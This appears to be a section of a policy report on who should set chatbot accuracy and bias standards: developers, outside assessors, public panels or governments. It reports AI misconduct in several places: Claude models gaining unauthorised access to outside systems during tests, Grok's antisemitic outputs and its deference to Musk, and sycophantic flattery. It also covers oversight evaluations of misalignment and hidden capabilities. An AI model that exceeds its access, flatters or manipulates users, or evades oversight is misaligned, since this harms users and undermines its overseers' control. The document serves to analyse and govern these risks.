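Flattery can also make users trust a chatbot less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which this happened when the chatbot was very friendly as well, because people found the combination insincere or manipulative. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after complaints that it was too sycophantic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes the decision to OpenAI's belief that customers found such a model unsettling and less trustworthy. Users can evidently punish blatant flattery, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to a milder kind.

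### Whether people check the answers

People over-rely on a system when they follow it even though it is wrong. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people reading a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

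Users may dislike designs that reduce their over-reliance on AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think for themselves, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI system's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing people an explanation did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so if a company let customers choose, they might pick the less protective version.

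The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has relied on a much more sweeping claim about users. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which proposes treating some undisclosed steering of chatbots' answers as deception, says that consumers accept AI outputs "without conducting any further fact checking over 90% of the time". Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that this claim is based on one AI developer's finding.

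PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC took the figure from a Forbes column whose headline said that 91% of users do not fact-check AI. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a non-profit that opposes the proposal, traced the column's claim to Anthropic's AI Fluency Index.

Anthropic had used its Claude models to look for 11 kinds of behaviour in conversations from one week in January 2026. One of them, checking "facts and claims that matter", appeared in 8.7% of the conversations. Forbes used the other 91.3% in a headline and the FTC then used the same figure, but its meaning changed in the process.

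Anthropic counted conversations, not users. If every user had ten conversations and checked facts in a random 8.7% of them, about 60% of users would have checked at least once. Many conversations also contain little to check, as when a user asks for help making a letter more polite.

Users who didn't visibly check an answer didn't necessarily accept it, either. Anthropic couldn't see whether they looked it up elsewhere, compared it with what they already knew, tested code or threw the answer away. In the same sample, users asked for changes or built on earlier answers in 85.7% of conversations, pointed out missing context in 20.3% and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%. The 8.7% is therefore best read as a minimum for how often one company's customers checked facts that week.

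In the study, users visibly checked facts in 5.5% of conversations where Claude produced something like a document or an app, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. This is concerning because people may question polished work less. Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in such tasks, or that users may test the result outside the chat.

In its response to the FTC, the National Consumer Law Center cites a 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 76% of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. The poll measures opinions, and people may still use answers they say they distrust. FDD (2026), a think tank that also wrote to the FTC, cites research on behavior, which found that people click on the sources cited in AI search summaries only 1% of the time. They might check in other ways, or not care enough to check, but most are not opening the links that would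 let them catch a mistake.

### Persuasion

A user could check every fact in an answer and still be misled by which arguments it includes. This matters more if chatbots are persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The debaters had chosen the policies, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking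 to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote almost 300 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between the kinds of persuader, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

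Participants could hardly tell which claims were accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to participants feeling that they had learned a lot. This is the most direct evidence against relying on users to judge accuracy in conversation, although the participants had no particular reason to look things up.

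The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. In a separate experiment, Claude had more than three times the effect of professional canvassers on donations to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

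In all these conversations, someone had instructed the AI system to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot more like a slanted one in ordinary use. In their experiment with 3,160 people, the chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

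The two studies are consistent if people change their minds mainly when they spend time on an argument. A hidden slant has few chances to persuade users, because most conversations are about something else. This should reassure people who fear that a biased chatbot will change its users' views without their noticing. A one-point shift could still matter in a very close vote if millions of people used the same chatbot, but the experiment covered only one policy and doesn't show how people would vote.

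Individual choice also handles open persuasion better than other kinds, because users know what they are getting and can ask for the other side. This is less reassuring when someone else controls the model doing the persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models. Users could not prevent this by changing their own settings.

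### Separate standards and shared facts

Even if everyone chose well, individual choice might be bad for the public. A 2023 New Atlas article warned that people might use their settings to stay in a "comfortable cocoon" of existing beliefs. A conservative and a liberal who asked about the same tax bill might get different facts, different experts and different accounts of what the other side wanted. That would make it harder for them to argue with each other or compromise.

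Defenders of choice can reply that people have always chosen their newspapers, and that most don't read only one side. In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, Guess (2021) found from Americans' web browsing records that most people had fairly moderate media diets, whatever their politics. A small group of partisans accounted for much of the traffic to highly partisan sites. If chatbot users are similar, most will keep the default or something close to it. A chatbot can also calmly explain an opponent's case at any hour, which few newspapers or family members do.

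The comparison with newspapers is imperfect because people know when they have bought a partisan paper, but a chatbot that remembers its user's opinions can adjust to them without being asked. Adam Johnson told ChatGPT how he usually votes, but he didn't ask for an answer that suited a Republican. The flattery experiments suggest that many people would mistake the adjusted answers for objective ones.

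One compromise is to let users choose the tone, the length and whether to hear one side or several, while facts such as the voting deadline and the text of the tax bill stay the same for everyone. The chatbot could also label answers that draw on information about a user's politics, and show the default answer beside the personalized one. Somebody still has to decide which facts are fixed and what the default should be, and those decisions affect all users.

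### Asking the public as a group

In 2023, Altman also thought society would have to agree on "very broad bounds" for AI systems, and that countries and then users could choose within them. His ideal was for everyone on Earth to deliberate in something like the convention that wrote the US Constitution. He admitted that this was impractical and wondered what might come close.

Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried a small version that year. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The two organizations recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region, and asked what rules an AI system should follow. Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

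Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. The researchers then selected statements that had support in both groups, using a score that multiplies the share agreeing in each. Leaving out a small correction for statements with few votes, the formula is:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200. If 98% of A and 40% of B agree with a statement, 86% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.39. A second statement, supported by 75% of A and 70% of B, has 74% support overall but scores 0.53. The second statement ranks higher, so the larger group can't simply outvote the smaller one. Maximum equal approval protects minorities in a similar way, but it applies to single answers instead of general rules.

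The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as principles for a "constitution", a list that a model uses during training to judge its own answers. About half of the ideas overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality, and making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on a test covering nine characteristics, such as age and disability, and did equally well in language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. The two models had similar political leanings, so asking the public didn't remove whatever slant the models had learned elsewhere. Anthropic later added a principle from this work, about respect for disability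 rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024.

The method works best on questions that don't divide people. A statement that one group likes and another rejects gets a low score and drops out, so the developer has to decide the disputed matters. Nearly everyone can support a rule that AI should be impartial, but they may disagree about whether a particular answer on immigration follows it.

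OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) instead asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank several possible replies to sensitive questions and explain their preferences. OpenAI compared their rankings with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Its staff turned the disagreements into proposed amendments and adopted only some of them. The exercise changed the Model Spec directly, but it changes ChatGPT only as far as OpenAI succeeds in training its models to follow that document.

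Participants in both projects mostly gave their opinions separately, without the discussion Altman had imagined. Meta came closer in 2023, when it ran a forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing material, discussed chatbots in small groups and put questions to experts. Discussion lets people hear objections before they settle on an answer, but it costs more and gives the organisers more influence, because they choose the briefings and experts.

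### What authority a panel has

A randomly chosen panel of a thousand people can represent a country fairly well, since the share who agree with a rule will usually be within about three percentage points of the national figure. But a group that makes up 1% of the population would have only about ten members on the panel, too few to show reliably what the group thinks. And a panel of Americans can't represent the people who use the same chatbot in India or Brazil.

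Resembling the public also doesn't give a panel authority over it. People left out of the Anthropic exercise hadn't voted for the participants and couldn't remove one who did a poor job. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such panels the power to decide. She argues that if members change their minds after studying a subject, they no longer think as the public does, so other citizens would have to defer to them blindly. She would rather use panels to inform and challenge the wider public debate.

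Ireland has used a citizens' assembly in roughly this way. Starting in 2016, 99 randomly selected people and a judge discussed the country's near-total ban on abortion, among other issues, and recommended a much more liberal law. Parliament then debated the matter and put a constitutional change to a referendum in 2018, which 66% of voters approved. The change drew its authority from the referendum, in which people who disagreed with the assembly could also vote.

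AI companies' panels have had no such second stage. Boucher made this point about OpenAI's early promises by distinguishing influence, where a company listens to feedback, from ownership, where people decide what gets built and who profits. He also asked which society would define the "limits defined by society", and how. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the questions, edited or interpreted the answers and decided what to adopt, so their panels only gave advice. That advice may be good, and may be better than what a company would get by asking only employees in San Francisco, but the company can't use it to claim the public's consent.

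A company could give a panel more influence by promising in advance to adopt its recommendations or publish reasons for refusing. It could let people outside the panel comment on draft recommendations, and call a new panel when the model or public opinion changed. Personal settings would help those who still disagreed, except where the panel had set a limit for everyone.

Panels have a stronger claim when the people affected are easy to identify. For a chatbot on Arizona's election website, the state could draw a panel from its own voters, including Spanish speakers and people whose ballots officials had rejected. The panel could hear what further testing would cost and what voters would use in the meantime, then recommend how many wrong answers in 1,000 to accept. The election office would still make the decision, and voters could hold the elected official in charge responsible.

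## Leaving the decision to developers and independent assessors

When Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the public, they kept the final decision for themselves. Some people think it should stay with them, because nobody else knows the models as well or can correct them as quickly. Others want independent assessors to decide instead of companies or governments.

### The case for developers

A developer can read its models' instructions, training data and activity logs, while outsiders usually see only the answers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model activity,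 which no outside body could have done without access to those records, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about.

Developers can also act quickly, while an outside assessor can only report a fault and wait for the developer to fix it. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes or withdraw a bad update within days, as OpenAI did with its overly flattering version of ChatGPT.

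Companies also have a reputation to lose. A hospital or law firm that buys a model can test it on its own work and cancel the contract if it does badly. This pressure is weaker for faults that customers rarely notice.

### What the companies publish

Customers can hold a company to its promises more easily if those promises are public. OpenAI publishes its promises in its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its own in Claude's constitution.

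OpenAI released the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five core values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. On politics, the 2025 version told models to take an objective point of view by default, but also to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Users could override the rule on objectivity and ask for a one-sided answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

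In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. They say Claude should never create a false impression, whether by lying or by choosing which true facts to emphasise. Claude can be diplomatic, but they consider it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

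Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should lean towards balanced information, use neutral terms, not volunteer its political opinions, and be willing to make the best case for most viewpoints. An organization that builds a service on Claude may change these defaults, for example to run an openly partisan campaign chatbot, but may not have Claude deceive users with false information.

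Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Hand's epistemic criterion is based on evidence and arguments rather than consensus, and the constitution's rule about matching confidence to evidence is closer to his view. The two instructions to Claude can conflict when the public is divided but the evidence is strong, and Claude then has to work out which matters more.

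Anthropic deliberately accepts this kind of uncertainty. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw, though they acknowledge that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate. By contrast, Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules for action. An outsider can check more easily whether a model has broken a rule than whether it has shown poor judgement.

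Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, but neither sets a failure rate above which a model is unfit for release. Guo and Wolfe (2026), writing for OpenAI, introduced tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec, but these tests can't determine how large a shortfall is acceptable.

The constitution also has gaps. It covers Anthropic's general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that it doesn't specify who must approve changes. An article quoted in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* raises the question of how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers investigating the company, or to users comparing Claude with its competitors. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to help people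 without favouring Anthropic's interests, but also to be careful about harming the company's reputation. These aims could conflict when a fair comparison favours a competitor.

The companies' staff also have that conflict of interest, because the people who judge whether a model is ready work for a business that earns money by releasing it. They choose the test and the pass mark, and can revise either after seeing the results. Brookings warned in 2025 that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic could game their own tests of political bias.

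### What happened to Grok

A developer can change a chatbot's behavior without telling its users. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for approval, and the company removed the instruction.

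On 14 May, Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had altered the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, against company policy, to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

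A worse incident followed in July. On the 6th, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about political incorrectness.

On 12 July, xAI apologised and gave a different explanation. It said that an update late on 7 July had restored old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. As a result, xAI said, Grok had echoed extremist users. The historian Angus Johnston objected that in one widely shared example, Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself and kept it up while users argued against it.

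Publishing the prompts helped, because journalists could see the change of 6 July. But the public apparently learned about the old instructions only from xAI's explanation, so outsiders couldn't check whether that explanation was complete. The review process xAI promised in May also didn't prevent the July failure.

xAI blamed the May incident on an unauthorised change, but the owner can also change Grok's answers deliberately. Brookings describes how, in July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to "fix in the morning". The next day, a new version of Grok named low birth rates instead. Review by colleagues offers little protection against a change that the head of the company wants.

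The new version, Grok 4, also sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and should find out what its makers thought. The company changed the prompt to call for independent analysis. In August, about six weeks after releasing Grok 4, it published a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests.

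Brookings tested seven chatbots in 2025 with two political quizzes, asking each question three times in separate conversations, and compared the answers with results from 2024. Grok had moved clearly to the right on one quiz. Brookings found no evidence that the other mainstream chatbots had become meaningfully more conservative, even though the Trump administration was pressing AI companies over what it called "woke" AI.

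Even Grok's shift was inconsistent, because the other quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a handful of conservative outlets but still came out liberal on both quizzes. It is evidently easier to change an answer that has annoyed the owner than to change a model's politics as a whole. The finding about the other companies is somewhat reassuring, but quizzes are a crude measure, all the mainstream companies have released newer models since, and a small change on one topic could easily have gone unnoticed.

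### What independent assessors add

Supporters of independent assessment think developers and governments both have too much at stake to judge whether a model is trustworthy and unbiased. A developer loses money if its model fails, and a government has an interest in what chatbots tell voters about it. An assessor that depends on neither could give every company's model the same test and publish the results.

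Outsiders can do much of this work without anyone's permission. The researchers who tested chatbots on voting rules or political controversies did so by sending them questions. Outsiders can learn from such tests that a chatbot gives wrong or slanted answers, but usually not why. To find out why, they would need to see the company's instructions, test results and records of changes.

Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to search more thoroughly. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents. In August 2026, its staff were gathering records to share with METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, when they came across a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic might not have found if it hadn't been preparing to share its records.

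### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own judgement that its models are safe enough. These reviews cover catastrophic risk rather than wrong or biased answers, but they show what an assessor can learn from inside a company and how much of that the public sees.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably limit the damage from milder kinds. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm is low.

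METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reader told only that METR agreed wouldn't know how little of Anthropic's argument it had endorsed. METR's main reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable.

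The review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have removed passages or blocked publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Seeing the examples therefore made METR's assessment more accurate, but no one else could check it because they were secret. Readers had to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent.

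METR had much more access for its next assessment, published in November. It examined AI that speeds up AI research, which is dangerous because models could improve faster than people can make them safe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed in its current models.

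METR may have reached a more critical conclusion because it had wider access, but the two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them can't prove this. In a companion assessment, METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but a company could give the same reason to hide embarrassing evidence.

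As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers then at least know which conclusions they cannot check. A regulator or a board committee could go further by reading the full version and confirming that the company had removed only real secrets.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four organisations that would send staff to work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

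Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect faults such as deception. They can question a handful of models and read the models' unedited reasoning, but Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any request to see more. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and the company's responses. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

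NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read internal staff messages about their work. Employees can tell an assessor which questions it has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and that they can ask to speak to more people.

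Apollo Research and OpenAI soon disagreed over access. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six of its staff would spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research complained in December that OpenAI had reduced the investigation to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

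Outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate, but they might not have heard about the dispute at all if Apollo had not secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. The programme's main weakness as a check on OpenAI is that the company can narrow it, because it is voluntary.

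### Licensing the assessors

Legislation could give assessors more authority. In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". Elected officials would set the standards AI companies must meet, such as a maximum accident rate, and the government would license private specialist bodies to work out how to test for them and make sure companies met them. Companies would have to hire one of these bodies but could choose which.

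Bills in US states have adapted the idea under the name "independent verification organisations". An early version, California's Senate Bill 813, proposed in 2025 that the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence if someone sued it for an injury caused by its model.

Supporters expect that defence to attract developers without the state having to write detailed technical rules, which would soon be out of date. But the defence would also shift risk onto the public, because anyone harmed by a fault that a certifier missed might find it harder to get compensation from the developer. If developers can choose their certifier, they also have a reason to choose a lenient one, and the state would have to notice the leniency before it could revoke the certifier's licence.

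People also disagree about whether assessors should need a licence. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require assessors to have one. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

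Without licences, a developer could satisfy a legal requirement by hiring an assessor that has little expertise or is reluctant to criticise its clients. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the rules for whoever would assess it. But few organisations can do this work, and a demanding licence could exclude small non-profits. A government could also use licences to punish assessors who reached conclusions it disliked. That risk would be greatest for tests of political bias, because the officials granting the licences would belong or answer to one of the parties that chatbots are supposed to treat fairly.

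A government could require licences only for assessments that have legal consequences, such as those that give a developer a defence in court. Universities, newspapers and campaign groups could then keep testing chatbots and publishing what they find.

### The comparison with financial auditing

Investors face a similar problem with company accounts, because managers know the most about a company's finances and have the most to gain from making them look good. American law therefore requires listed companies to have an outside auditor. Its arrangements differ from those of an AI assessor such as Transluce in several ways:

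| | Auditor of a listed US company | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Who chooses | A committee of directors who are independent of management | Transluce and OpenAI agree to work together; OpenAI approves the staff |
| If the company withholds evidence | The auditor may have to qualify its opinion or decline to give one | Transluce can report what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |
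| What the public sees | The auditor's opinion and the accounts | A report from which OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |

Some of the protections in auditing came after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had hidden debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to expose. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so an auditor who upset the managers risked losing both. Congress responded in 2002 by giving independent directors the job of hiring auditors, banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and creating a board to inspect audit firms.

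An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence that these arrangements matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes together, the result doesn't show how much was due to payment alone.

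AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and an independent body could assign the assessors. Refusing a fee, as Transluce does, removes one source of pressure, but an assessor that wants to be invited back or to keep its access to unreleased models still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Non-profit assessors also depend on donors, who may have opinions about AI.

Auditors' liability is harder to copy. Investors can sue an auditor who carelessly approves false accounts, and a court can compare the auditor's work with established professional standards, but AI assessment has hardly any. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which covers matters such as access and independence, not how many wrong answers a chatbot may give. Without established standards for their work, assessors who were liable for every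 fault they missed might refuse to assess anything.

Auditors also don't write the accounting rules they apply. In the United States, a separate private body writes them under the supervision of a federal regulator. An assessor of political bias has no comparable rules and must choose a definition of neutrality. That choice can change how a chatbot scores, and being independent of the developer doesn't give the assessor any special authority to make it.

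Assessors could reduce both problems by certifying only narrow claims. An assessor could accept responsibility for finding that an Arizona election chatbot made fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 answers in each language, because other experts could repeat the test. It could also report how liberals and conservatives each rated the chatbot's answers about abortion. But certifying the chatbot as "unbiased" would be a political judgement that the assessor had no mandate to make, and a court would have no agreed standard for deciding whether the assessor had been careless.

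## Leaving the decision to governments

When Apollo Research thought OpenAI had narrowed its investigation, Apollo could complain but couldn't make OpenAI widen the investigation. A government could, because governments can order companies to hand over records, fine them and take products off the market. The same powers would also let a government define bias to suit itself.

### The case for public authority

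Elected governments have a mandate that developers, assessors and panels lack. If a legislature set a limit on how often an election chatbot could give wrong deadlines, voters who found the limit too lax could vote out the members who chose it. They have no such power over OpenAI's board or the people who took part in Anthropic's public consultation.

This mandate is stronger for accuracy than for political neutrality. Supporters of every party want a chatbot to give the correct ballot deadline, and they disagree mostly about how much to spend on accuracy. But politicians who set a standard for neutrality have usually just beaten one of the sides the standard should protect. Winning an election, though it entitles them to change taxes, doesn't make them good judges of whether a chatbot describes their opponents fairly.

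Governments can also force companies to hand over evidence. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the public had only xAI's explanation of what had gone wrong. A regulator could have demanded the company's logs and internal messages, and penalised it for withholding them. The FTC can order companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions.

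Many people also can't protect themselves. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) points out that consumers have no practical way to check whether the data behind a model is biased. It cites an experiment in which researchers planted false data, and AI systems reached false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and noticed the manipulation only 6% of the time. Other people never chose the AI system that affects them. An applicant for a housing grant can't switch to another city's software if the local software wrongly flags the application.

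A government that has these powers may not use them well, or at all. FDD adds that federal agencies cannot inspect the training data of the models they buy, because purchasing rules don't require vendors to report it.

### Conditions on federal purchases

The US government first set standards for the models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles. In December 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought turned those principles into instructions for agencies in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

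The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The other principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

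The word "intentionally" matters because the leftward lean of most leading models may have come largely from their training text. A vendor could argue that nobody put it there on purpose and that the model therefore complies. The exception for judgments that users can readily see could also allow an openly partisan model.

The order describes neutrality in general terms, but its examples of ideological bias come from one side. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that it lists "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". A model that promoted a conservative dogma would break the same rule, but the order gives officials no example of one.

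Under the memo, every vendor must supply four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which explains what the model is and isn't for;
- a model card or similar document, which usually summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

An agency can ask for more if it plans a sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public. It can request the system prompt, the kinds of answers that safety filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. It can also ask about training done abroad and changes the vendor made to comply with other governments' rules, which would include those of Colorado and the European Union. Agencies should generally not demand a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

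The memo contains no threshold, so two agencies could read the same test results and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. But contracts must make compliance a condition of payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a fault.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, shows how one agency applies these instructions. It covers contracts in which AI is a main part of the purchase, but for now it excludes those under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories.

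The letter gives officers a contract clause under which a model, by default, "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This is stricter than the executive order, because even an unintended systematic lean would breach the clause. Taken literally, the clause would also forbid a model to favour the view that vaccines work over the view that they don't, which would conflict with the duty to be truthful. An official would have to decide which questions are open, as teachers do under Hand's criterion.

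The clause requires vendors to test for bias, using pairs of opposing prompts where feasible. Most leading models would probably do well on such a test, since they scored above 90% on Anthropic's version. But some of the same models might fail if the department tested default responses, as the Washington Post did. It is also unclear who designs the tests, because the clause calls them both "Contractor provided" and "Government-defined". If the vendor designs them, it can choose a kind that its model passes.

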